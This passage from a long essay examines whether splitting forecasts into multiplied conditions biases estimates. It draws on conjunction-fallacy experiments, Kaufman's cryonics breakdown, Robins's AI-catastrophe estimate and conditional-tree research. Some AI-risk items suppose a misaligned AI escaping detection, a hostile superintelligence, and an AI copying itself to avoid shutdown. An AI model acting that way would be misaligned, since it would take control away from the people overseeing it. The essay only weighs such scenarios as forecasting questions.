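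In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. This group gave an average of 0.47%, although its scenario required the same suspension of relations and an invasion as well.

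Students made the same mistake about floods. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

A plausible cause makes a story more convincing even though it adds a requirement. This is a reason to distrust direct estimates of detailed scenarios, but not necessarily of bare outcomes such as "Trump wins the nomination". The analysts who considered only diplomatic relations may have estimated too low a probability because they hadn't thought of Poland. Different people answered the two questions, so the results show that at least one average was wrong, but not which one.

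Some of the dispute about these experiments is over wording. People who rate "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" might take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by having people rate each description on a scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also asked 62 physicians whether they had assumed that the patient had only the symptom listed, and 60 said no.

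Other changes had more effect. When people chose which description of Linda to bet on, the error rate fell to 56%, though a later experiment with unambiguous wording found the error equally common with and without bets. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. The error was also more common when the events were causally linked. In one group of students, 58% thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another group, asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the error.

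Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) raise a broader objection in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. They analysed 604 experiments and found that psychologists changed their methods in the 1970s. Earlier researchers often let participants learn from repeated draws, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Later researchers mostly gave participants written descriptions, and concluded that people were prone to error. Lejarraga and Hertwig think the new methods explain much of why psychologists' conclusions changed.

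The students in Basel did learn from repeated draws, and their estimates were still too high. But they saw draws only from single boxes and never learned how often a pair came up. A forecaster facing an unprecedented event is at best in a similar position. He may have some record of how often the individual conditions hold, but nobody has seen the whole chain happen.

### Risks with many possible causes

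People make the opposite error when any one of several events would be enough. Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, an article on this bias, takes an example from a management textbook by Max Bazerman. The reader compares three bets on drawing marbles from a bag, putting each marble back before the next draw:

| Bet | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| A red marble in one draw, when 50% are red | 50% |
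| A red marble seven times running, when 90% are red | 48% |
| At least one red marble in seven draws, when 10% are red | 52% |

Most people think that drawing seven red marbles in a row is the most likely result and that drawing at least one red marble in seven tries is the least likely. The true order is the reverse. Fischhoff's participants made a larger error. They gave a 67% chance that at least one of twelve single spinners would land in the black, but their own estimates for those spinners implied 99.6%.

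Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) explains both errors by anchoring, the habit of starting from a number and adjusting it too little. People start from the probability of a single event and don't lower it enough when every event must happen, or raise it enough when only one needs to. Tversky and Kahneman expected planners to be too confident that a project would finish on time, because many things have to go right. They expected people to underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor would malfunction, because the failure of any essential part can cause it.

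A direct estimate of a risk could therefore be too high or too low. People tend to overrate the chance of a disaster that requires many separate things to go wrong, and to underrate the chance of one that any of many different faults could cause. Applying these experiments to the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares requires first deciding whether catastrophe or survival requires more separate things to happen, which was a large part of what they disagreed about.

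### Estimates of the single conditions

Yudkowsky's third complaint concerns the numbers that are multiplied together, and the marble experiments provide some evidence about them. In the experiment with 29 students, two of the boxes held 95% solid-coloured marbles. In every round, the students saw 40 draws from each box, 38 of them solid, yet their average estimates for the two boxes were 83% and 82%. For a box with 50%, their average estimate was 53%. In the later experiment, students working from memory gave 34% for a box with 25%.

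These estimates tend towards the middle of the scale, as critics complain. If six independent conditions each have a probability of 95%, their joint probability is 74%. Someone who estimated each at 83% would get 33%.

But leaning toward the middle of the scale raises the product when the conditions are unlikely. If three conditions each have a 25% chance and someone puts each at 34%, the joint probability comes out at 3.9% instead of 1.6%. The complaint that listing conditions makes an estimate too low therefore applies to lists in which most conditions are likely to hold.

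The lean toward the middle was smaller among students who could see their earlier estimates on the screen. Their average estimate was 83% for a box where the true figure was 85%, and 28% for the box where it was 25%. A forecaster estimating whether a government will ban a technology has much less evidence than a student who has watched a hundred draws from a box, so his estimates may lean further, but an experiment with marbles can't show how much further.

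The chain rule also needs conditional probabilities, which the marble experiments did not involve. In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) showed people brief displays of shapes and asked them to estimate several probabilities. People's direct estimates of P(A|B) were poorly predicted by dividing their estimates of P(A and B) by their estimates of P(B). A forecaster who multiplies his conditional probabilities may therefore get a different answer from the one he would give if he estimated the whole chain directly. The mismatch doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The clearest evidence about the direction of the error is still Aina and colleagues' experiment with coloured balls, in which people changed their estimates too little when they only imagined seeing a ball.

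### What people miss when a list leaves it out

Other experiments concern lists of alternatives, any one of which would produce the outcome. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and, last, all other problems. Groups that included experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

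Some people saw a diagram with three of its branches missing. They should have counted the missing cases under "all other problems", but they largely failed to do so. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, meaning that people gave too little weight to causes that did not readily come to mind.

This supports the complaint about alternative routes. An analyst who has just listed six conditions for an outcome will probably underestimate the chance that it happens some other way, unless he first tries to describe some of those other routes. Adding a residual term for them to the formula is still better than leaving it out.

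Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. For example, people tend to give a higher probability to death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to death from "an accident", although the two mean the same. Later experiments found exceptions, especially when the listed examples were unlikely.

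People with relevant experience show the effect too. Thirty-two men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the chance that someone had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave higher estimates than those who considered ways the person could still be inside.

Support theory also applies to chains of conditions, because each necessary condition is a way for the outcome to fail. The probabilities of conditions are multiplied, while those of the separate ways to fail are added. Silver's six stages of doom were six ways for Trump to lose, and support theory predicts that spelling them out will make winning seem less likely, even if nobody multiplies any probabilities. The lower estimate could be a distortion, or it could correct an earlier failure to think of the obstacles.

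In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described another effect of lists. People who divide 100% among several possibilities start near equal shares and often don't adjust far enough. Their estimates are drawn towards 25% each when there are four possibilities and 20% each when there are five.

A condition either holds or fails, so an equal share would be 50%. Suppose the true probability of each of six conditions is 90%, and a forecaster moves a quarter of the way from there towards 50%. He estimates 80% for each condition and multiplies the six estimates to get 26%, when the correct product is 53%. This would explain the middling numbers that Yudkowsky complains about, but Fox and Clemen's finding is about rival possibilities, and they did not study this task.

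Support theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them will add up to 100%, but they don't always. Experimenters asked one group how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and another group how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%. Each group apparently doubted whichever claim it saw. Carlsmith tried to detect this habit by turning his premises into reassuring ones.

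### Whether breaking up a question improves accuracy

Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that breaking a problem into factors improved estimates of numerical quantities that were extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. For example, a person with no idea how many tyres a country buys each year may get a much better estimate by multiplying the number of cars by the number of tyres each car uses in a year.

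Probabilities are a harder case. A guess about tyres can be a thousand times too high or too low, so there is plenty of room for improvement, and errors in the factors can partly cancel. But when conditions are nearly certain, errors in estimating their probabilities are mostly underestimates, so multiplying tends to compound them.

Few researchers have compared forecasts made in parts with forecasts made directly. The blogger niplav (2024) quotes a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how little work there had been in the previous 25 years. One exception was an experiment by Robert Edmundson, in which people predicted how a series of figures would continue. They did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In another experiment, people were more accurate when they estimated the effects of several special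 events one at a time.

Those tasks involved numbers that rise and fall over time, not conditions that must all hold. The review also reported a warning from Paul Goodwin and George Wright that breaking up a judgement can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or when there are so many that people get tired. The later conditions in a breakdown are often less familiar or harder to think about. For example, it may be easier to estimate whether a candidate will win than whether he will survive a contested convention after four surprising victories.

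niplav tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training data ended. In one version of the test, niplav asked the model only for a probability. In the other, niplav asked it to list necessary and sufficient conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the estimates.

The breakdowns were clearly more accurate, with an average logarithmic score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for the direct estimates. This score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a perfect forecaster scores zero. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to what happened was about 81% for the breakdowns and about 64% for the direct estimates.

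The result surprised niplav, who had given the direct estimates a 75% chance of doing better. But only the breakdown instructions let the model reason before answering, so their advantage may have come from that reasoning rather than the breakdown itself. niplav suspected this too, and thought it slightly more likely than not that telling the model to think step by step would beat the breakdown.

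The example in the instructions also included a condition that may not be necessary. It gave a 47% chance that someone's wife would bring home bread, based on four conditions: she remembers, the car works, the bakery is open, and it has bread left. The car is necessary only if she can't walk to the bakery. The error is tiny because the car had a 99% chance of working, but the model was learning the format from a flawed list.

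The products could also have been too low and still have scored better. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 40% scores −0.59, and one who gives every event 10% scores −0.54. The second forecaster's estimate is half the true frequency, but it gets the better score because 40% is further from 20% than 10% is. After the test, niplav still thought that multiplication pushes estimates towards zero, but that the benefit of clearer thinking outweighs this.

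### What forecasters say about their own methods

Successful forecasters often recommend breaking a forecast into steps. A Good Judgment Project participant recalled, in a comment on a Facebook post by Jeff Kaufman, that the best forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted the comment. Another forecaster, in a discussion of Carlsmith's report, said that better forecasters often use breakdowns, and that the longest one he recalled using had four steps.

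He also suggested why breakdowns might work in international politics. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and to react too strongly to early signs of them. After a border clash, they may jump straight to the probability of a war. Listing what else would have to happen brings the estimate back down. On this account, breakdowns lower estimates, as Yudkowsky warned, but this helps when the estimates would otherwise be too high.

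These reports come from people with relevant experience, but they don't measure how well the method works. The Good Judgment Project scored its participants' forecasts, so there is good evidence that some of them were unusually accurate. But those forecasters may also have read more, revised their forecasts more often or chosen better comparisons. Their scores don't show how they would have done on the same questions without breaking them into steps. Four steps is also a short list compared with others in this dispute, and forecasters get feedback on questions that resolve within a year or so, which nobody gets on forecasts about 2070.

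### A direct test of the charge

None of these experiments tests whether multiplied conditional estimates of real events come out too low. To test that, researchers would have to collect breakdowns for many real questions, wait for the answers, and compare the average product with the share of events that happened. They would also need direct estimates for the same questions from people who had spent as long thinking about them. niplav's experiment came closest, but niplav reported only overall scores, not whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

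niplav proposed a small version with people. Four forecasters, spending 20 minutes on each question, could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, choosing at random between a breakdown and some other method. That might reveal a large difference on ordinary questions, but it would say almost nothing about very small probabilities. If 35 breakdowns gave an average of 2% and the true average was 5%, the expected number of events would be about two instead of one. With 1,000 breakdowns it would be 50 instead of 20, which would be hard to put down to luck.

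## What a list of conditions brings into view

Even if researchers ran such a test and found that breakdowns give probabilities that are too low, people would still need some way to estimate an unprecedented risk. A breakdown may be more accurate than a direct guess. In the spinner experiments, people's direct estimates of the least likely chains were about forty times too high.

Direct estimates also leave their conditions unstated. In September 2011, Jeff Kaufman was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year for cryonics. People he met through LessWrong put the chance of revival at 1 in 2, while a friend whose opinion he respected put it below one in a million. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), Kaufman called these numbers "opaque" because neither came with reasons. He couldn't tell whether the disagreement was about freezing, the companies that store the bodies or future technology.

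A crowd's direct estimate is no easier to interpret. The newsletter article *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports that 436 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 5.8% chance that a person frozen today would wake up with their mind and memories intact, down from around 30% in 2021. The forecasters may have learned something about brain damage, or more sceptical people may have joined, but we can't tell which from the number alone.

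### Thirty-one ways for cryonics to fail

Kaufman wrote in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) that he would pay at most about $10,000 a year for something certain to work, so at $300 a year he needed cryonics to have at least a 1 in 33 chance of working. He then listed 31 things that could go wrong and gave each a probability, assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. Revival requires avoiding all of them, so each condition in his breakdown is the absence of some problem.

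| Part of the process | Largest dangers | Chance that something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen (13 items) | Freezing doesn't preserve enough of the brain, 50%; other, 35% | 86% |
| Staying frozen (7 items) | Everyone dies, 30%; the chosen company closes, 30%; other, 30% | 80% |
| Being revived (10 items) | Nobody develops the technology to read the brain, 50%; reading it costs too much, 40%; other, 40% | 93% |
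| Anything else (1 item) | Other, 5% | 5% |

The chance of avoiding every problem is

0.137 × 0.199 × 0.068 × 0.95 = 0.0018

or 1 in 567. Kaufman later wrote, in a reply to Yudkowsky, that two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics would work, and that he became far more sceptical when he made the estimate. A hopeful story about waking up in the future had become 31 separate claims. Both sides of the dispute would expect his estimate to fall at that point. Defenders would say that he had noticed what the story required, and critics that a long list lowers any estimate.

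Kaufman's numbers give the critics some support. He would have got the same result from 31 conditions with an 82% chance each. With an 89% chance each, the product would have reached his threshold of 1 in 33, and few people can reliably tell 82% from 89%.

On the other hand, correcting a few large numbers would not have changed his decision. If he had removed all four items for "other" problems, which together accounted for a 74% chance of failure, the estimate would have risen to 1 in 147. If he had also assumed that freezing preserves everything, it would have risen to 1 in 74. To change his mind, a critic would have had to show that he was too pessimistic about many items.

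### What readers corrected

Readers responded to particular items on Kaufman's list, and he revised his estimates. He had given a 20% chance that some of what makes a person who they are is missing from the physical structure of the brain, partly because he thought the brain's electrical activity might matter. He lowered this to 2% when a reader pointed out that people recover after this activity has fallen to undetectable levels. He had earlier lowered his estimate for accidental thawing from 40% to 5%, after someone explained that a large frozen mass can survive a brief equipment failure.

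Other readers thought some items didn't belong on the list. Kaufman had included a 10% chance that he would no longer be able to afford the fees, but he would also stop paying them in that case, so this shouldn't count against signing up in the same way as the other failures. He had also included the chance that his cryonics company would be full, and a reader replied that another company could take him.

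Some corrections pointed to a lower chance of success. Kaufman had given a 6% chance that he would die too suddenly for anyone to freeze him in time, and in the discussion he wondered whether it should be 20%. His largest revision was also pessimistic. A neuroscientist argued on LessWrong that freezing irretrievably destroys details of the connections between brain cells, and by December 2012 Kaufman had raised the chance that freezing doesn't preserve enough from 50% to 95%. In that month's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), his overall estimate was 1 in 1,500.

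A breakdown also lets people look for records on one condition when there are none for the whole outcome. Nobody has revived a frozen person, but cryonics organisations have been storing bodies since the 1960s. In 2013 a reader counted 85 years of operation across three organisations, one of which had let its bodies thaw. At that rate, the chance of a century without a failure is (84/85)¹⁰⁰, or about 30%. The reader treated the 70% chance of failure as a crude upper limit, since the surviving organisations had designed their arrangements to prevent another thaw, and thought 10% was reasonable. One failure is very little data, but it gave readers some evidence to discuss besides their intuitions.

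The list also helped identify ways to make revival more likely. One idea was plastination, which preserves brains chemically at room temperature. Kaufman noted that the brain would then no longer depend on a company staying open, competent and legal. In his 2011 numbers, the four items about companies closing, thawing the body by mistake or becoming illegal after the person's death cut the chance of success roughly in half. Plastination could therefore have roughly doubled that chance if it preserved the brain as well as freezing does.

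### Where the disagreements were

One reader regrouped Kaufman's 31 items under eight headings and gave his own probabilities.

| Cause of failure | Kaufman | Reader | Effect of the reader's figure on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical obstacles, including cost | 90% | 30% | 7 times higher |
| Other | 74% | 0% | 3.9 times higher |
| Society doesn't keep or revive the person | 63% | 20% | 2.1 times higher |
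| Collapse of society or human extinction | 44% | 25% | 1.3 times higher |
| A ban | 27% | 5% | 1.3 times higher |
| Nobody freezes the person, or the brain decays first | 27% | 15% | 1.2 times higher |
| Mistakes by the company | 24% | 10% | 1.2 times higher |
| The brain isn't the whole person | 20% | 5% | 1.2 times higher |
| Any of these | 99.8% | 71% | 164 times higher |

The reader wrote 56% for Kaufman's chance of collapse or extinction, but that is the chance of avoiding both, so the table has 44%.

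The reader estimated a 29% chance of success, 164 times Kaufman's estimate. Their different answers on technical obstacles and "other" problems alone account for a factor of 27. They would learn more by discussing brain preservation than bans, because changing Kaufman's answer on bans to the reader's would make little difference to his estimate.

In December 2012, Kaufman asked five friends on a bus from New York a revised list of 24 questions. Everyone settled on an answer to each question before anyone shared theirs, so that people would influence one another less.

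| Person | Chance that revival fails | Chance that freezing doesn't preserve enough |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 35% | 0% |
| Jim | 80% | 35% |
| Mick | 89% | 15% |
| Julia | 96% | 60% |
| Ben | 98% | 33% |
| Jeff Kaufman | 99.9% | 95% |

Kaufman differed most from the others on freezing. If he had accepted Jim's 35%, his chance of success would have been thirteen times as high, at about 1 in 115, but still lower than anyone else's. He was also more pessimistic about whether companies would survive, whether anyone would develop the technology to read a frozen brain, and whether future people would be interested enough to pay to use it.

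These six estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, while the two direct guesses that prompted the exercise differed by a factor of at least 500,000. But the six people belonged to one social circle and heard one another's answers as they went along, so their closer agreement doesn't show that the list made their estimates more accurate.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Kaufman's answer

In a comment on the forum version of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Yudkowsky called the list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He wrote that he could make success sound almost certain by grouping the ways to fail into one or two categories and splitting the ways to succeed into many. A reader replied that splitting up the failures counters the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating what a project will require. The reader added that listing the ways to both fail and succeed is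 better than listing neither.

The reply is persuasive, and it also points to a weakness in Kaufman's list, which included almost no ways to succeed. Kaufman assumed that people would revive him as a computer simulation. Another reader asked about repairing and reviving the body itself. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, his 2016 answer to Yudkowsky, Kaufman put the chance of this succeeding below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect cells during freezing are toxic, so he ignored it. But his 2012 total was only 0.07%. If he meant the chance of the whole route, a figure just below 0.1% would have more than doubled that total. If he meant only the final step, given a body frozen well and kept frozen, the addition would be far smaller.

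Yudkowsky also made a more specific objection, which Kaufman could check against evidence. Yudkowsky said the neuroscientist had misunderstood what it means to lose information, because damage that can't be repaired may still leave enough traces for someone to work out what was there before. Other readers disagreed with each other about whether the neuroscientist had considered this. If Yudkowsky was right, Kaufman's 95% was much too high.

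### Robins's eleven claims

Liam Robins first estimated the risk of AI catastrophe in June 2025, aiming to leave none of his assumptions "unstated or unchallenged". He had just debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about AI risk, and took eleven claims from him. Robins gave probabilities for nine, leaving out one that repeated another and one about whether pessimists reason badly.

| Claim | Probability |
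|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence won't arrive by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| People will detect a misaligned AI and stop it | 20% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can align superintelligent AI | 20% |
| Aligned superintelligence leads to a good future | 80% |
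| A hostile superintelligence spares humanity | 1% |

He combined these in a flowchart and got a 30.6% chance of catastrophe, lower than the 37.5% he gave when he looked back a year later. Multiplying the probabilities along the route in which a hostile AI defeats every safeguard gives about 18%. The rest of the 30.6% presumably comes from other branches, such as one in which people align the AI and the future still goes badly.

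Robins then multiplied his estimate by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were not behaving as if they expected disaster. These adjustments reduced his estimate to 2.76%.

He called these numbers Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, but he multiplied the probability by them instead. Multiplying odds of 0.306 to 0.694 by all three factors gives a probability of 3.8%. The mistake is easy to find because he wrote out the calculation.

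Readers mostly disputed the adjustments, not the eleven claims. One pointed out that, with Robins's arithmetic, the three factors limited the answer to 9%, whatever he thought about AI. The same reader suspected that Robins would have chosen different factors if the first part had come out differently. Robins had expected an answer between 1% and 5% before he began, and he acknowledged that readers should be suspicious when a person's evidence supports what that person already believed.

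A government official wrote that Robins greatly overestimated what senior officials know about emerging risks, and would have dropped that evidence. Another reader quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, as saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

The most damaging objection concerned the factor of 0.2. Robins had relied on a study that Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, in which the sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. He took this as the view of superforecasters, but a reader noticed that the researchers had deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. Their low estimates are therefore weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believe. Without this factor, and with the odds calculated correctly, Robins's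 estimate is about 17%.

Readers also disagreed about what the estimate was supposed to cover. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who had taken part in the study, put the chance of doom at 20% to 30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%. He counted futures in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, without control over what happens to them as doom. Robins had written under the claim about aligned AI that he would be content with a benevolent AI in charge, because he cares about pleasure and pain and not about human control as such. A reader who values self-government can agree with all of Robins's factual judgements and still give that claim a much lower probability.

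Writing an assumption down doesn't give it any support. Robins admitted that his 80% estimate for a good future after alignment rested on "nothing but vibes".

### Questions that would change a forecast

Robins's readers could discuss his assumptions but had no quick way to test them. Policymakers who want early warning need conditions that will hold or fail soon. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, has developed a method for finding such questions.

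For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 and which events along the way would change that estimate most. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, used quick ratings to choose a smaller set, and asked eight sceptical superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts rated some of the same questions.

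In a conditional tree, the forecaster estimates the risk both if the event happens and if it doesn't, so alternative routes stay in the calculation. A question is valuable if the event is reasonably likely and the two conditional probabilities are far apart. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is 1 when a forecaster thinks an outcome is 50% likely and falls to 0 when she is certain either way:

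H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a particular event is 20% likely, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.811 now and would average 0.769 once she knew whether the event had happened. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty on average.

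McCaslin and colleagues compared thirteen of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the thirteen were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The popular questions were easy to beat, since most of their writers were not trying to predict extinction.

The rankings within the set are much less reliable. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. Most of its score came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, half of this person's original 0.1% estimate came from futures that included the event. The other superforecasters thought the event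 was more likely, but it hardly changed their estimates of extinction risk.

If nobody has built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of the risk by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that nobody had built general AI of any kind. The two groups could have agreed on the probability of this condition without noticing that it moved their risk estimates in opposite directions.

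The method also relies on people predicting how they will change their minds, and the experiment with coloured balls suggests they do this badly. Metaculus opened the extinction question and four of the indicators to the public in August 2024. When the first questions resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues want to check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

Finding good questions is difficult for AI systems too. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight language models to name an earlier event that would move the price of each. The best model's questions scored 0.016 on the entropy scale, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Better models have come out since. The test also shows how much the wording of a condition matters.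 For a question about whether the items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another whether they would arrest and charge one. The price moved sharply at the arrests. The charges came four days later and added little new information, so the second question scored almost nothing.

### Disagreements that run through the whole list

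Rosenberg and colleagues used similar questions to find out why two groups disagreed about AI. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts read background papers and argued for eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the experts spent a median of 31. The experts' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

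One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. They pointed out that a question that could settle most of a large disagreement is unlikely to exist, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

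The exercise was better at ruling out explanations. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the experts. They were also fairly close on whether AI would have some very bad effect within a thousand years, at 30% and 40% respectively. They disagreed largely about speed. The experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

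Rosenberg and colleagues found that differences in outlook lay behind this. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The experts started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Someone's outlook can affect every number they give for a list of conditions, even if it isn't one of the conditions. The correlated answers of Carlsmith's reviewers also suggest this.

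### Whether a list obscures the truth

A reader of a draft of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI feared that his method would obscure the truth, and a second reader expanded on this worry. The second reader thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes one simple argument and examines it from every side until he finds a flaw or a surprising consequence. Carlsmith, with his chain of six probabilities, seemed instead to combine pieces of different worldviews without testing whether any one worldview made sense as a whole. The reader also thought Carlsmith had made his task harder than Bostrom's while believing he had made it easier, because an argument that is only probable gives its author fewer chances to catch a mistake.

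Carlsmith replied that he wanted to assess an argument that many people already accepted and were spending a lot of money on, not to find a world-changing insight. He also thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* could easily be read as an argument in several steps. Bostrom hadn't put probabilities on the steps, so readers couldn't tell how likely he thought disaster was. And testing a worldview for consistency proves little, because "Bob has always been wrong before, but he'll be right this time" is consistent.

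He accepted that breaking a claim into conditions can mislead, but said that refusing to do so can hide how much the claim requires. He also expected his critics to dispute the premises, or to describe likely catastrophes that the premises left out, rather than accept his probabilities and object only to multiplying them. Nate Soares's later answers supported this expectation, since Soares gave much higher probabilities for the same premises.

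The second reader still had a point about mixing worldviews, but the method can allow for it. Someone unsure between two outlooks can fill in the list once for each and average the products, as with the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers.

A list can also set the terms of the discussion. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends putting one's own numbers into another person's breakdown, because correcting a flawed model is much easier than making a new one. But people who start from someone else's list may also adopt its flaws. The reader who regrouped Kaufman's items later explained that he had put the chance that the brain isn't the whole person as high as 5% because he had started from Kaufman's 20%.

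Another author can break the same subject down quite differently. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, on Ralph Merkle's website, the person lives if someone develops and applies the technology for revival before the information in the brain is lost beyond recovery. Merkle's framework leaves open whether revival means repairing the body or running a simulation, while Kaufman's conditions assume a simulation. Someone who fills in only Kaufman's list may never ask about the difference, although several of his readers did.

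### Using the list without trusting the product

In the same discussion, Carlsmith gave a range of 0.1% to 40% for the overall risk, which is too wide to be of much use as a forecast. But he thought people could argue more productively about a number for each premise than about a bare claim that the risk is "significant". Soares and Carlsmith found their main disagreement this way, without having to trust the product of those numbers.

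How accurate the product must be depends on the decision. Kaufman only had to know whether his chance of revival was above 1 in 33. Someone dividing a budget between AI safety and preventing pandemics needs to know roughly how large each risk is, and an estimate ten times too low could send most of the money to the wrong place. That person needs to identify the assumptions, get their probabilities about right, and cover the main ways each catastrophe could happen.

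A forecaster can also write out the conditions, learn what she can from them, and then give a direct estimate that differs from the product of their probabilities. One of Carlsmith's reviewers did this, with a product of 44% and a direct estimate of 65%. The higher figure may be better if the reviewer had thought of a common factor or a missing route. But unless the reviewer explains the extra 21 points, other people can't check them, just as Kaufman couldn't check his friends' guesses about cryonics.

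## A worked estimate with the errors checked

Physicists understand how a solar storm could cause a long blackout, but nobody has seen one do it to a whole continent, so a forecaster has to estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. Suppose she wants the chance that, in the next ten years, a storm leaves much of a continent without electricity for over a month. The probabilities here are invented, except for a few with a named source.

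*A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an eruption on the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which creates voltages along power lines. These voltages drive currents through the ground connections of large transformers, the machines that raise and lower voltage between parts of the grid. The currents can overheat the transformers and make the whole grid's voltage unstable. In March 1989 a solar storm brought down Québec's grid in about ninety seconds and left over six million people without power for about nine hours.

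The forecaster can work in this order:

1. List the conditions and multiply their probabilities.
2. Look for a fact that links the conditions, and do the sum separately for each case.
3. Add the alternative routes.
4. Split a condition and see whether the product stays the same.
5. List what it would take to avoid the outcome.
6. Compare the result with someone's direct estimate.
7. Vary each number over a believable range.

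Links come before alternative routes because they change how often each condition fails, and so how much room the other routes have.

### The first list

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| A severe storm hits within ten years | 10% |
| Operators fail to protect the grid | 40% |
| The storm destroys more large transformers than there are spares | 40% |
| Replacing them takes over a month | 50% |

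The product is 0.8%, or 1 in 125.

The 10% depends on what counts as severe. The forecaster chooses a storm the size of the Carrington event of 1859, the usual benchmark, which disrupted telegraph networks around the world. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) puts the chance of a comparable storm within ten years at 10.3% or 3.0%, depending on which statistical curve is fitted to past storms. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) gives 3% to 12% per decade. The chance would be much higher if weaker storms counted. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) estimates a 25% chance per solar cycle, which is about eleven years, of a storm stronger than the one in 1989.

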